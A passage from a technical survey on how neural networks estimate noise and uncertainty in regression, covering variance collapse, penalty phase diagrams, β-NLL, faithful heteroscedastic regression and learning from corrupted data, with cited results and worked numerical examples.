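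The method relies on training to assign scatter to z and signal to the weights, but training can assign them wrongly. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) shows this with a one-unit network whose output for positive values is W(x + z). Suppose the true W is 1. An example with x = 2 and z = 1 then has an output of 3. But W = 2 and z = −0.5 also give 3, and W = 2 reproduces the output of every example if z becomes (z − x)/2. The two versions fit the training data equally well. On a new example, however, z comes from the prior and no longer compensates for the wrong W, so the wrong version predicts 2(x + z), doubling both the signal and the standard deviation of the noise.

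More data makes this worse. The prior gives higher probability to values of z near zero, and −0.5 is closer to zero than 1 is. Each example has its own z, while the whole network shares one W, so the preference for the smaller values grows with the number of examples. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the chance that some wrong solution of this kind is more probable than the truth approaches 1 as the data grow. In four of five trials on Depeweg's two-peaked dataset, the best-scoring solution placed probability where there were no data.

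The remedy starts training from the weights of an ordinary network, with every z at zero, so that the weights have to explain the signal first. It then accepts only solutions in which the inferred z values follow the prior and are independent of x. This improved the predictions and the uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. Fitting the data does not ensure that z is independent of x, so separating noise from signal in these networks depends on enforcing that assumption.

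### Random hidden units

Hidden units are the values a network calculates between its input and output. In early stochastic networks, each random unit switches on or off with a probability that depends on the input. Each pattern of on and off units gives a simple output distribution. According to *Techniques for Learning Binary Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* (2014), the mixture of all these distributions can approximate any distribution, including one with several peaks. A single unit that is on half the time would be enough to represent the valve. Training rewards the mixture for matching the targets, so the randomness represents noise.

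Thirty binary stochastic units have more than a billion patterns, and the exact loss for the mixture has a term for each one. *Simplified Stochastic Feedforward Neural Networks* (2017) calls exact training intractable for this reason. In practice, training uses a sample of the patterns.

Later methods often use Gaussian hidden units. *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes networks in which each layer predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit of the next layer. The unit's value is μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number. This form lets gradients reach both μ and σ. The training loss adds a reward for large σ to the classification loss, which alone would tend to shrink σ. An example with a wrong label is hard to classify anyway, so its σ grows and it has less influence on the weights. A large σ can therefore flag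 a doubtful label, but it doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, because its size depends on how strong a reward the designer chose.

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) randomly varies the hidden units' activation functions, trains on the ordinary task loss, and measures uncertainty by how much predictions differ between runs. That loss does not train these differences to match the scatter of the targets, so they are better understood as a warning of unreliable predictions than as an estimate of noise.

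Where randomness enters a network does not determine what it represents. *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (2026) explains that in a wide network, many independent random changes to the weights feeding one unit add up to roughly Gaussian noise at that unit. Fixed weights with a random threshold at each unit give the same distribution, so the outputs for a single input can't show whether the weights or the units were random. The difference appears only across inputs, because one draw of the weights shifts the predictions at 119°C and 120°C together, while fresh noise in the units shifts each one separately.

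### Gaussian neural networks

Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, treat the values of the hidden units as noisy data. Each unit has a learned expected value and a variance that depends on the network's activity. An inner loss adds up the Gaussian NLL over all the units, using each unit's actual value as the target. Training minimises this together with the ordinary loss, keeping the two in a fixed ratio so that neither dominates. The inner loss is mainly meant to prevent overfitting by penalising unusual activity. The simpler version, in which each unit's variance depends only on its own value, predicted better than ordinary networks on nine of ten datasets and tied on the tenth, although the four gains in classification were no more than 0.2 percentage points.

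To estimate uncertainty, the method adds random draws with the learned variances, scaled by a hand-set constant, to the hidden values and collects the outputs. On four of five regression datasets, this gave a better test NLL than an ordinary network with a variance output. On the fifth, predicting age from photographs, it was much worse (7.57 against 4.50). The classification results were mixed. Since the targets do not appear in the inner loss, the variances are not fitted to the noise in the targets. A good NLL here therefore shows that the error bars are useful, not that they estimate the noise correctly.

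Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß also doubt that an ordinary variance output measures noise alone. The network learns the variance from the difference between prediction and target, which includes the model's own errors as well as the noise, as in the example where the mean was stuck at 131. This extra variance disappears once the network learns the mean well, so the objection matters most where data are sparse.

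They also suggest that inputs far from the training data should receive high variances. But the loss is computed only on the training inputs, so it doesn't force the variance to rise elsewhere. Their experiments did not separate noise from lack of data, so the suggestion remains untested.

### Learning the noise-free distribution from corrupted examples

A network trained to imitate noisy pressure readings also reproduces the sensor's noise. An engineer who wants the distribution of the true pressures can find its variance by subtracting the sensor's known error variance from the variance of the readings. Recovering the whole distribution is called deconvolution. *Sensing Theorems for Unsupervised Learning in Linear Inverse Problems* (2022) proves that if the noise is independent and its distribution is known and, for example, Gaussian, only one distribution of true values could have produced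 the distribution of noisy readings.

The theorem gives no limit on the number of examples needed, which can be enormous. Jitter with a standard deviation of 2 kilopascals flattens ripples in the distribution that repeat every 8 kilopascals by a factor of 3.4, and ripples that repeat every 4 kilopascals by a factor of 139. Restoring the finer ripples also multiplies the sampling error by 139. Because that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings, compensating for it takes about 19,000 times as many readings.

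Some kinds of corruption are easier to undo. *Ambient Diffusion* (Daras, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models on images that were missing most of their pixels at random, in known positions. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. These models normally learn by predicting clean images from versions with added noise, but here there were no clean images to predict.

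Scoring the model only on the surviving pixels fails because the model can then output anything for the missing ones. Daras and colleagues therefore erased a few more pixels from each training image, gave the model the further-damaged version and scored it on every pixel that survived in the original damaged image. The model can't distinguish the added gaps from the original ones, so it scores best by predicting every pixel well. This works for any corruption in which each part of the image has some chance of being scored, whatever input the model receives. It would fail if a speck of dust hid the same pixel in every photograph.

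The models learned the distribution of the clean images reasonably well even when every training image was missing 90% of its pixels. Daras and colleagues also adapted a large existing model to 3,000 images of faces with 80% of the pixels missing and some added noise. A version adapted to the intact images often produced near-copies of them, while the version trained on the damaged images did not, though its images were of somewhat lower quality. The generation procedure is only approximate, and at high levels of corruption it tends to fill gaps with an average of the possibilities, much as a squared-error network returns 134 for a tank that reads 129 or 139.

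Added Gaussian noise has proved harder to undo than missing pixels. *SFBD-OMNI* (2025) reports that training a diffusion model from scratch only on data with this noise would take an unrealistically large number of examples, but that adding a small set of clean examples makes it practical. It also describes Ambient-o, a method that adds more noise to the corrupted examples until they are almost indistinguishable from clean examples with the same noise added. These examples then help the model learn the noisier steps of generation.

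*DiffEM* (2025) trains diffusion models in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model generates a guess at the clean version of each corrupted example, and a new model trains on the guesses. Drawing the guesses is the hard part because a diffusion model does not directly provide the distribution of clean images given a corrupted one. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) learns a correction to the path by which a related kind of generative model turns random noise into data. It also describes a method that needs only a program that simulates the corruption, not a formula for it.

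In each case the corruption is known. Tachella and Davies (2026) explain in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* that, with enough knowledge of the noise, it is sometimes possible to write a loss that uses only the corrupted data but whose average equals the loss on clean data plus a constant. Training on this loss then leads to the same solution as training on clean data.

Without that knowledge, a wrong guess about the noise distorts the result. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with a variance of 9. If the engineer assumes a jitter variance of 4 when the true value is 1, her model will generate pressures with a variance of 5 instead of 8. She can't detect the mistake by testing the model on held-out readings from the same sensor, because adding the assumed jitter back gives the correct total variance of 9.

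When only some of the data are corrupted, and by an uncertain amount, adding enough noise can hide the difference between corrupted and clean data. *ADG* (2025) does this for recorded data used to train decision-making systems, and learns the noisier steps from approximate distributions. The finer details must come from another source.

More measurements can sometimes identify the noise. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) proves that this can be possible when the signal has several related components. *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* (2024) proves a similar result for two measurements of the same quantity with independent errors, provided that extreme values of the signal are rare enough. Two sensors on the tank could thus reveal the variance and full shape of the distribution of true pressures, but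 not a constant bias that both sensors share.

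## Noise mistaken for signal, and signal mistaken for noise

A mean-variance network learns the noise level from its residuals, and training can make those residuals much too small or much too large. They become too small when the model fits the noise as well as the signal, as happens in linear regression, which predicts the target as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a regression fits 20 coefficients to 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1. On average, each coefficient absorbs as much squared noise as one example contributes, so the squared residuals add up to about 80 instead of 100, an average of 0.8. New targets at the same inputs would have an average squared residual of 1.2, because the fitted mean has an average squared error of 0.2. With 100 coefficients, the regression passes through every training target and all the residuals are zero, however noisy the data are.

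A linear regression fits some of the noise in its training data, so its residuals tend to underestimate the noise variance. With 100 examples and 20 coefficients, statisticians correct for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by 80, the number of examples minus the number of coefficients. With 100 coefficients, the correction gives zero divided by zero, so it can't estimate the noise. Neural networks often have far more weights than examples.

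### Why the variance collapses

Suppose the network's mean passes exactly through the tank's hot reading of 139. That reading then adds only ½ log σ² to the NLL. This term is 0 at a variance of 1, −2.3 at 0.01 and −4.6 at 0.0001, and it falls by another 2.3 each time the variance is divided by 100. If the variance can shrink at this temperature alone, the losses on the other readings stay finite, so this one exact fit lets the total loss fall without limit. If the mean passes through every target, even a variance that is the same at every temperature can shrink to zero.

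The collapse speeds up as the variance shrinks. With a residual of zero, the gradient with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 at a variance of 1 and 50 at a variance of 0.01. The mean also becomes unstable, because its gradient is the residual divided by the variance. As Stirn and Knowles point out, tiny errors in the mean can cause very large updates. For example, a residual of 0.1 with a variance of 0.0001 gives a gradient of 1,000.

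The collapsed network looks excellent on the training data but can do badly on new readings. Suppose it predicts a mean of 139 with a variance of 0.01 at 120°C, and the next reading at that temperature is 134. Its loss on that reading is about 1,248, compared with 1.6 for a network that predicts a mean of 134 and a variance of 25.

### Why the mean can stay flat

The usual cure for overfitting is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss and so favours smoother functions. Applied to the mean, it can cause the opposite failure. A variance flexible enough to match each residual r individually has its best value at r². Substituting that into the NLL leaves

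log|r| + ½.

Suppose the network predicts a mean of 117, halfway between the tank's cool and hot averages, at every temperature. It misses a typical cool reading of 100 by 17. With the variance fixed at 1, reducing this error to 1 would lower the loss by 144. If the variance instead matches the squared residual, the same improvement lowers the loss by only 2.8, so even a weak penalty on the mean can outweigh it. The mean then stays at 117, and the network treats the signal as noise, predicting a standard deviation of about 17 at 20°C, where the true value is 1.

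The formula may also explain why the curve rarely settles partway to a target. The slope of log|r| has magnitude 1/|r|, so the pull towards a target strengthens as the curve approaches it and weakens as the curve moves away. Under squared error the pull weakens as the curve approaches, so a penalty can hold the curve partway.

### Two penalties and five outcomes

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, mapped what happens between these extremes. They used one network for the mean and another for the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and penalised them separately. Their loss is

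ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ)[γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²],

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the mean network and ‖φ‖² is the same sum for the precision network. The number ρ sets how much the data count against the penalties, and γ sets the mean's share of the total penalty. Dividing the loss by ρ shows that the NLL competes with a penalty of strength a = γ(1 − ρ)/ρ on the mean and b = (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)/ρ on the precision. Both a and b can be any positive number, but ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1, so every combination fits inside a square.

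Wong-Toi and colleagues call this square a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. It has five regions.

| Region | Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both underfitted | very strong overall | flat | flat |
| Mean underfitted | fairly strong, mostly on the mean | flat | varies, and absorbs the signal |
| Noise overfitted | weak, nearly all on the mean | does not overfit | matches each residual |
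| Mean overfitted | very weak, or nearly all on the precision | passes through the targets | close to zero |
| Stable | between the others | follows the signal | follows the changing noise |

Some boundaries are gradual and others are abrupt. The sharpest separates a flat mean from one that passes through the targets, and a small change in the penalties can move a network from one side to the other. The stable region between these two extremes is comparatively narrow.

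### Replacing the networks with curves

Wong-Toi and colleagues tested whether the diagram depended on the design of the networks. They used field theory, a method from physics for describing quantities that vary over space, such as the height of a water surface, and finding the shape with the lowest energy. They replaced the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions, a mean μ(x) and a precision Λ(x). These functions have no weights to penalise, so the researchers penalised the average squared slope of each function instead. For linear models, this is equivalent to the penalty on the weights.

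For one input spread evenly over its range, the best pair of functions must satisfy two equations, in which a double prime marks curvature:

Λ(μ − y) = 2a μ″

(μ − y)² = 1/Λ + 4b Λ″

In the first equation, the residual weighted by the precision balances the curvature of the mean. In the second, the squared residual equals the predicted variance plus a term for the curvature of the precision. If b is zero, the predicted variance equals the squared residual at every point. If a and b are both zero, no solution exists, because the first equation requires every residual to be zero and the second requires every squared residual to equal a positive variance.

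When the inputs are unevenly spread, their density also enters the equations, with effects that a later section describes.

Wong-Toi and colleagues solved the equations numerically, on grids of up to 4,096 points, and got diagrams with the same regions as those of real networks. The boundaries were less sharp than the networks', and the theory doesn't explain exactly where they fall or why some are abrupt. It supports the claim that the five regions don't depend on a particular architecture, but engineers can't yet use it to choose penalties.

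*On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, proves that the field theory has no finite minimum if either penalty is missing. In the proof, the mean passes through every target and the precision is a constant, C. A constant has no slope, so the precision penalty is zero, and the loss falls without limit as C grows.

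The same trick works when both penalties are present, because the penalty on the mean adds only a fixed amount to the loss. A best solution is therefore guaranteed only if the precision has a ceiling. The paper's existence proof depends on this assumption, though the paper describes it as a mathematical convenience. In a real network, the penalty on the precision network's weights can replace the ceiling. A huge precision needs large weights, whose penalty grows with their square, while the reduction in the loss grows only with their logarithm.

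These proofs concern a fixed set of targets. With unlimited noisy data, the loss still has the finite minimum derived earlier.

### Experiments on simulated and real data

The 2023 experiments used three simulated curves with 64 points each, four public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and ClimSim, a large climate simulation. The UCI tasks were to predict concrete strength, house prices, power plant output and the resistance of yacht hulls, and each had between 204 and 6,379 training examples. The networks trained on ClimSim learned to predict one quantity, solar flux, from 124 inputs, using about ten million examples.

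For the simulated and UCI data, Wong-Toi and colleagues tried 22 values each of ρ and γ and trained every combination six times. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units and fitted only the mean during the first half of training. The same regions appeared in the same order on every dataset but began at different penalties. On the concrete data, networks with one or two hidden layers gave similar diagrams.

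Averages over six runs can hide large differences. In the 2025 version, some networks overfitted and others underfitted, even though they were trained with identical penalties and differed only in their random starting weights. Numerical solutions of the field theory hardly varied between runs. An engineer who trains one network near a boundary could therefore get either overfitting or underfitting by chance.

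### Searching along one line

Testing every combination of N values for each of the two penalty settings requires training N² networks. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduced this to N by searching only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which runs from a heavily penalised mean in one corner of the square of settings to an almost unpenalised mean in the opposite corner. On this line, the mean penalty a and the precision penalty b are related by a = b²/(1 − b), so the mean penalty shrinks much faster as both weaken. When the precision penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the mean penalty falls from about 0.011 to about 0.0001. Test errors along the line fell sharply and then rose again, so the line did cross a region of better fits.

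The penalty search was compared with β-NLL, a modified loss that limits how much the predicted variance slows the learning of the mean. In the 2023 results, β-NLL sometimes failed badly, with an average squared error of about 852 on house prices, compared with 1.22 for the penalty search. It no longer did so in the 2025 results, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from unstable training. The table shows the 2025 averages over six runs on test data. The error in the spread is the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the residual.

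| Dataset | Mean error, penalty search | Mean error, β-NLL | Spread error, penalty search | Spread error, β-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sine wave | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Concrete | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Power plant | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33 |
| Solar flux | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The penalty search had the smaller spread error on all five real datasets, but a small spread error doesn't guarantee a good noise estimate. On the sine wave, the search's mean error and spread error were both 0.7968. The two errors are equal when the predicted standard deviation is zero, because the whole residual then counts as an error in the spread. The reported calibration error, the gap between predicted and observed percentages, was 0.2499, close to the 0.25 expected from a network with zero-width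 intervals.

The size of the mean error fits the same explanation. Noise makes up about 51% of the variance of the sine data, so a perfect mean would have an error of about 0.51, while straight lines joining the noisy targets would have an error of about 0.85. The search seems to have chosen a network whose mean fit the noise as if it were signal. The power plant and yacht results show a similar pattern, with nearly equal errors for the mean and the spread and large calibration errors of 0.22 and 0.30.

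The Housing results look like the opposite failure. The targets are scaled to a variance of 1, so a mean error of 1.22 is no better than predicting the average price everywhere. Yet the calibration error was only 0.065, the lowest of the methods compared. Wong-Toi and colleagues had warned that severely underfitted networks often had the best calibration error, because it measures only the average over all inputs.

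The method used to choose the penalties probably explains part of this. It took the midpoint between the setting with the smallest mean error and the setting with the smallest spread error, both measured on the training data. Training error favors overfitting, because an exact fit has the smallest possible error on that data. The boundaries between regions are also so sharp that the midpoint can fall in a different region from either setting. Choosing by error on held-out data would be safer.

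Training without penalties was not always worse. On the power plant data, an ensemble of six unpenalised networks had the smallest errors of all, 0.018 for the mean and 0.009 for the spread. That dataset has only four inputs and the most examples of the four UCI datasets. But on the three simulated curves, the ensemble's spread error was infinite.

### Whether the mean needs a penalty

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) question whether penalising the mean is the right remedy, because tuning penalties for a very large network often takes too much computation. They also cite research on double descent, in which test error can rise as a model approaches the size at which it fits every training target, then fall again as the model grows further. A large network may predict new targets well even after fitting all the training targets exactly, and smoothing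 its mean could then make its predictions worse.

Linear regression shows that a model can fit noisy targets exactly without ruining its predicted mean. With the same 100 examples, inputs drawn independently from a Gaussian, and 20 coefficients, noise in the training data adds about 0.25 to the squared error on new inputs. With 1,000 coefficients, many settings fit every target exactly, and noise adds only about 0.11 to the error of the one with the smallest coefficients. The noise is spread thinly over many coefficients, so it has little effect on new inputs. The larger model also misses part of the signal, so it isn't always better overall.

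But the training residuals are still zero, so they can't be used to estimate the noise. Jordahn and colleagues found that many existing mean-variance methods worked well if the mean was trained until it converged and the scale of the variance was then corrected on held-out data. Without that correction, the predicted variances shrank almost to zero. Fitting the variance on held-out data leaves the mean unchanged, and a later section examines how well it works.

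How much an exact fit harms the mean depends on the data. With one input, as for the tank, a curve forced through noisy readings is also wrong between them, as the straight-line example for the sine wave shows. With hundreds of inputs, the noise can spread over more directions, so an exact fit can harm the mean less. Some of the evidence from Jordahn and colleagues comes from QM9, a collection of calculated properties of molecules, where the targets contain almost no noise for the mean to fit. The case against a penalty is therefore strongest for large networks with many inputs, and the sine data are a reason to keep one for small, noisy problems.

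### Setting the penalties from the training data

Bayesian methods can restrain the variance without a search. Stirn and Knowles put a prior on the precision, which adds a penalty to the training objective for departing from that prior. With a suitable prior, this penalty keeps the variance away from zero. More data usually weakens a prior's influence, but here every example has its own precision and therefore its own penalty. The prior has as much influence with a million readings as with a hundred, so a poor choice can leave a lasting bias in the noise estimate.

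Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, instead learned the penalties. A penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty means a narrower prior. They gave each layer its own prior and chose the widths that maximised the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets averaged over weights drawn from the priors.

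The average is highest for a prior of intermediate width. A very narrow prior allows only nearly flat functions, which can't produce the observed targets, while a very wide prior allows so many functions that few come close to the targets. Tuning a separate penalty for each layer by trial and error would be impractical, but this method can set the penalties without held-out data.

The marginal likelihood is an average that is impossible to calculate exactly for a deep network. Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian centered on the trained ones. If the fit depends on finely tuned weights, the Gaussian is narrow, which lowers the marginal likelihood. They updated the penalties every few passes through the data and also used the marginal likelihood to decide when to stop training.

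Predictions can also be averaged over the cloud of plausible networks, which adds uncertainty about the mean to the predicted noise variance. When averaged this way, predictions from networks with ordinary mean and variance outputs and learned penalties had the best score on five of the eight UCI datasets. Learned penalties alone did not prevent overconfident predictions. Without averaging, the same method's log-likelihood (the negative of the NLL) fell from 6.38 to −10.9 on the naval dataset and from −2.47 to −6.03 on Boston housing.

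Training was more stable when the network output the natural parameters of the Gaussian, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), instead of μ and σ². Without averaging, this version scored 6.68 on the naval data and −2.51 on Boston housing, so it showed no such drop.

Log-likelihoods on real data can't show whether a variance estimate is correct, but Immer and colleagues also built a test with known noise. They rotated images of handwritten digits by random angles and trained networks to predict the angle. The noise they added to the target depended on the digit, with a standard deviation of 1 degree for a zero and 100 degrees for a nine. To do well, a network had to recognise the digit as well as its rotation. They compared the predicted and true distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

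With ordinary mean and variance outputs, the learned penalties and averaging gave a divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.49 for the better of two β-NLL settings and 0.68 for an ordinary mean-variance network with a penalty chosen on held-out data. On images of clothing, with a different type of network, the advantage over the ordinary network was much smaller, 0.47 against 0.49.

*Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) trained a separate variance network together with a Bayesian neural network. Its tests included a time series with known noise, and it reports that the combination separated uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of data and improved the estimated mean.

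## How a predicted variance slows the learning of the mean

A penalty on the weights can keep a network's predicted mean flat, as in the underfitted regions of the phase diagram by Wong-Toi and colleagues. The mean can also stay wrong without a penalty, because training on the NLL gives little weight to the points the network currently predicts badly.

Suppose a relief valve lowers the tank's average pressure by 10 kilopascals between 70 and 75°C, where the noise variance is 4. Early in training, the network has learned the general rise with temperature but not the dip, so its predictions in that band are off by about 10. The variance that best fits those readings is then 4 + 100 = 104. The gradient for the mean is the residual divided by the predicted variance, so a residual of 10 gives a gradient of only about 0.1. A residual of 1 where the variance is 1 gives a gradient ten times larger.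 The network therefore learns the dip slowly, if at all. Until it does, it outputs a standard deviation of about 10 in the band instead of 2, and an engineer would mistake the valve's predictable effect for noise.

*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) proves that gradient descent raises the variance of a badly predicted example to its squared residual. The proof holds the residual fixed and assumes small enough steps, so it doesn't show whether the predicted mean eventually becomes accurate.

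### Fitting a sine wave

Seitzer and colleagues gave the best-known example of the mean failing to catch up. They trained networks on y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible typical error, 0.01, within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the NLL had not reached it after ten million. Other random starts gave the same result, and no optimiser they tried with the NLL brought the error below 0.1.

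Seitzer and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The first is in the network's features, the values in its last hidden layer. The outputs are weighted sums of these features. Early in training the features change almost linearly with x, so their weighted sums cannot form a wave. The network therefore learns the best straight line first and raises its variance to match the residuals. The line is locally stable because the targets above it pull the mean up about as strongly as the targets below pull it down. Escaping requires some asymmetry, such as the random choice of examples in each training batch. In the experiment, the fit began at the left end of the wave and spread slowly. The researchers measured how much the slopes of the features varied around each input. The variation grew in the parts that the network later fitted and stayed low in the part that remained stuck.

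Training with squared error gets past the straight line, so flat features can't be the whole explanation. The second cause is that the loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance. Where the network has learned the wave, its predicted variance falls towards the noise variance, 0.0001. Where the mean is still flat, the predicted variance stays near 0.08, the variance of the wave itself. An example in the fitted part then gets 800 times the weight of one in the flat part.

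All the examples share one set of network weights, so an update that changes the predicted mean in one place usually changes it elsewhere. Suppose an update would move the mean 0.01 closer to the targets in the flat part, where the typical residual is 0.28, and would also shift it by 0.01 in the fitted part. Under the NLL, the update lowers the loss on a typical flat example by about 0.035 but raises it on a typical fitted example by 0.5, so gradient descent will not make it. Under squared error, the decrease in loss on the flat example is more than 50 times the increase on the fitted one.

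The imbalance also reinforces itself, because each improvement in a region the network already fits well lowers the predicted variance there and gives that region still more weight. Seitzer and colleagues point out that dividing by the variance affects the mean in the same way as training on squared error and drawing each example with probability proportional to 1/σ². By this measure, the chance of drawing a given example from the badly fitted part fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

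### When a low weight is right

Weighting examples by the inverse of their variance improves the estimate of the mean when the variance really is noise. Suppose two sensors read the same pressure with error variances of 1 and 25, and the network knows which sensor took each reading. Inverse-variance weights of 25 to 1 give an average with an error variance of 0.96. Equal weights give 6.5, which is much worse than the 1 from using the better sensor alone.

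A large predicted variance affects the loss in the same way whether it comes from a poor sensor or from a curve that the network hasn't learned yet. On one dataset, Seitzer and colleagues trained a network with the NLL to predict how an object would slide when an agent acted on it. The network fitted the easy examples very accurately but barely learned a long tail of difficult ones. The difficult examples turned out to be the most important, because they captured the physical interactions.

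### β-NLL

Their remedy is to restore some of the weight that the division by the variance removes. The loss multiplies each example's NLL by its own predicted variance, raised to a power β between 0 and 1:

L = ⌊(σ²)^β⌋ · [½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)].

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient. Training uses the value inside them as a fixed multiplier and sends no learning signal back through it. The gradients of the ordinary NLL are therefore simply multiplied by (σ²)^β:

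∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/(σ²)^(1−β)

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2(σ²)^(2−β))

The second gradient is still zero when the variance equals the squared residual, so the multiplier changes how fast the variance is learned but not its optimal value. Without the stop-gradient, the optimal value would change. At β = 1, the loss would be ½σ² log σ² plus half the squared residual, and the optimal variance would be about 0.37 whatever the residual.

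If two examples have equal residuals but predicted variances of 0.01 and 1, the first gets 100 times the weight of the second at β = 0, which is the ordinary NLL. At β = 0.5 it gets 10 times the weight, because the loss now divides by the standard deviation, and at β = 1 the weights are equal. The table compares these settings on 12 UCI datasets and on the sliding-object task. Each count is the number of datasets on which a loss was the best of all the methods compared or statistically tied with the best.

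| Loss | Weights in the example | Best or tied for mean error | Best or tied for log-likelihood | Sliding object: mean error | Sliding object: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 100 to 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.0192 | 7.97 |
| β = 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 7 | 5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 |
| β = 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.0074 | 6.58 |
| Squared error | 1 to 1 | 12 | none | 0.0068 | none |

At β = 0 the network may never learn difficult examples. At β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error, but noisy readings count as much as clean ones, which gives an error variance of 6.5 for the two sensors. At β = 0.5 the sensors get weights of 5 to 1 and the error variance is 1.39, a modest increase over β = 0, with a much smaller risk that the network fails to learn difficult examples. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point, but on a task of predicting depth from photographs,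 the ordinary NLL had a better log-likelihood (−4.52) than β = 0.5 (−7.50) or β = 1 (−5.10).

Using the β-NLL seems to leave the noise estimate mostly unchanged. On a wave whose noise grew with x, the network learned almost the same standard deviations at every setting of β as it did with the ordinary NLL, within the range of the training data. One drawback is that the value of the β-NLL doesn't measure how good the network is, so users have to track the ordinary NLL and the error of the mean separately.

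### Training the mean as if the variance were absent

An older remedy, advised by Nix and Weigend, is to warm up by training the mean alone with the variance fixed at a constant, and then to train both together. During the warm-up all residuals count equally, and the second stage starts from a sensible mean. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a warm-up was enough to solve a sine problem on which ordinary training had failed, though the variance then seemed to overfit slightly.

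Someone still has to decide when the mean is ready. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, removed that decision. They call a mean-variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network trained on squared error without a variance output. Their network has a shared trunk, which turns the input into features z, and two small heads, which turn z into the mean and the variance. The loss for each example is

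L = ½(y − μ)² + ½ log σ² + (y − ⌊μ⌋)²/(2σ²),

where the variance head receives ⌊z⌋ instead of z. The first term trains the trunk and the mean head on ordinary squared error. The other two terms are the NLL, but the stop-gradients prevent them from changing anything except the variance head. If the two networks start from the same weights and see the same batches, every update to the trunk and the mean head is identical to the update in a network that has no variance output. The guarantee follows directly.

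Both parts of the change were necessary. On the naval dataset, with targets scaled to a variance of 1, the typical error of the mean was 0.025 for the faithful network and 0.533 for a network trained with the ordinary NLL. Using only the squared-error gradient for the mean gave 0.207, because the variance's gradient still disturbed the trunk. Blocking the variance's gradient from the trunk without changing the mean's gradient gave 0.581. β-NLL came close to the faithful result at β = 1 (0.026) but not at β = 0.5 (0.159).

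Stirn and colleagues also used their method to recover a known noise level. They added noise to images of handwritten digits in a pattern that depended on the digit, then trained one model on the noisy images and another on the clean ones. Both predicted variances include the model's errors in reconstructing the images, so subtracting the variance for the clean images from the variance for the noisy ones leaves approximately the added noise, and the difference reproduced the pattern. They then did the same with measurements of how well guide molecules for the gene-silencing system Cas13 work, using averages of repeated experiments as the cleaner data. The more effective guides seemed to have noisier measurements.

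The drawback of this guarantee is that a faithful network can never predict the mean better than squared error does. When some examples are noisier than others, giving them less weight can improve the predicted mean. On one set of averaged Cas13 measurements, β-NLL with β = 0.5 had a typical error of 0.272, against 0.279 for both the faithful network and squared error.

The variance head also has to use features learned only for predicting the mean. Suppose the age of the tank's sensor affects its jitter but not its average reading. Training doesn't push the trunk to keep that information, so the variance head may never receive it. Jordahn and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiments, where the faithful method had the worst NLL of the four mean-variance methods on all ten molecular properties. It also often ranked the molecules wrongly, with larger errors where the predicted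 variance was smaller.

None of these losses stops the variance from shrinking along with the training residuals. On the small Boston housing dataset, the faithful network predicted the mean with less error than a network trained with the ordinary NLL (0.304 against 0.374), but its log-likelihood was far worse (−17.4 against −2.04). *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested such losses on networks that infer the hidden parameters of a simulation. Fitting the variance to residuals on examples not used to train the mean gave a better log-likelihood than standard training, and β-NLL with β = 1 achieved less than a tenth of that improvement. A stop-gradient loss adapted from the faithful method also left the network overconfident.

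### Natural-parameter outputs

A third approach keeps the NLL but has the network output the natural parameters of the Gaussian, as Immer and colleagues did:

η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²).

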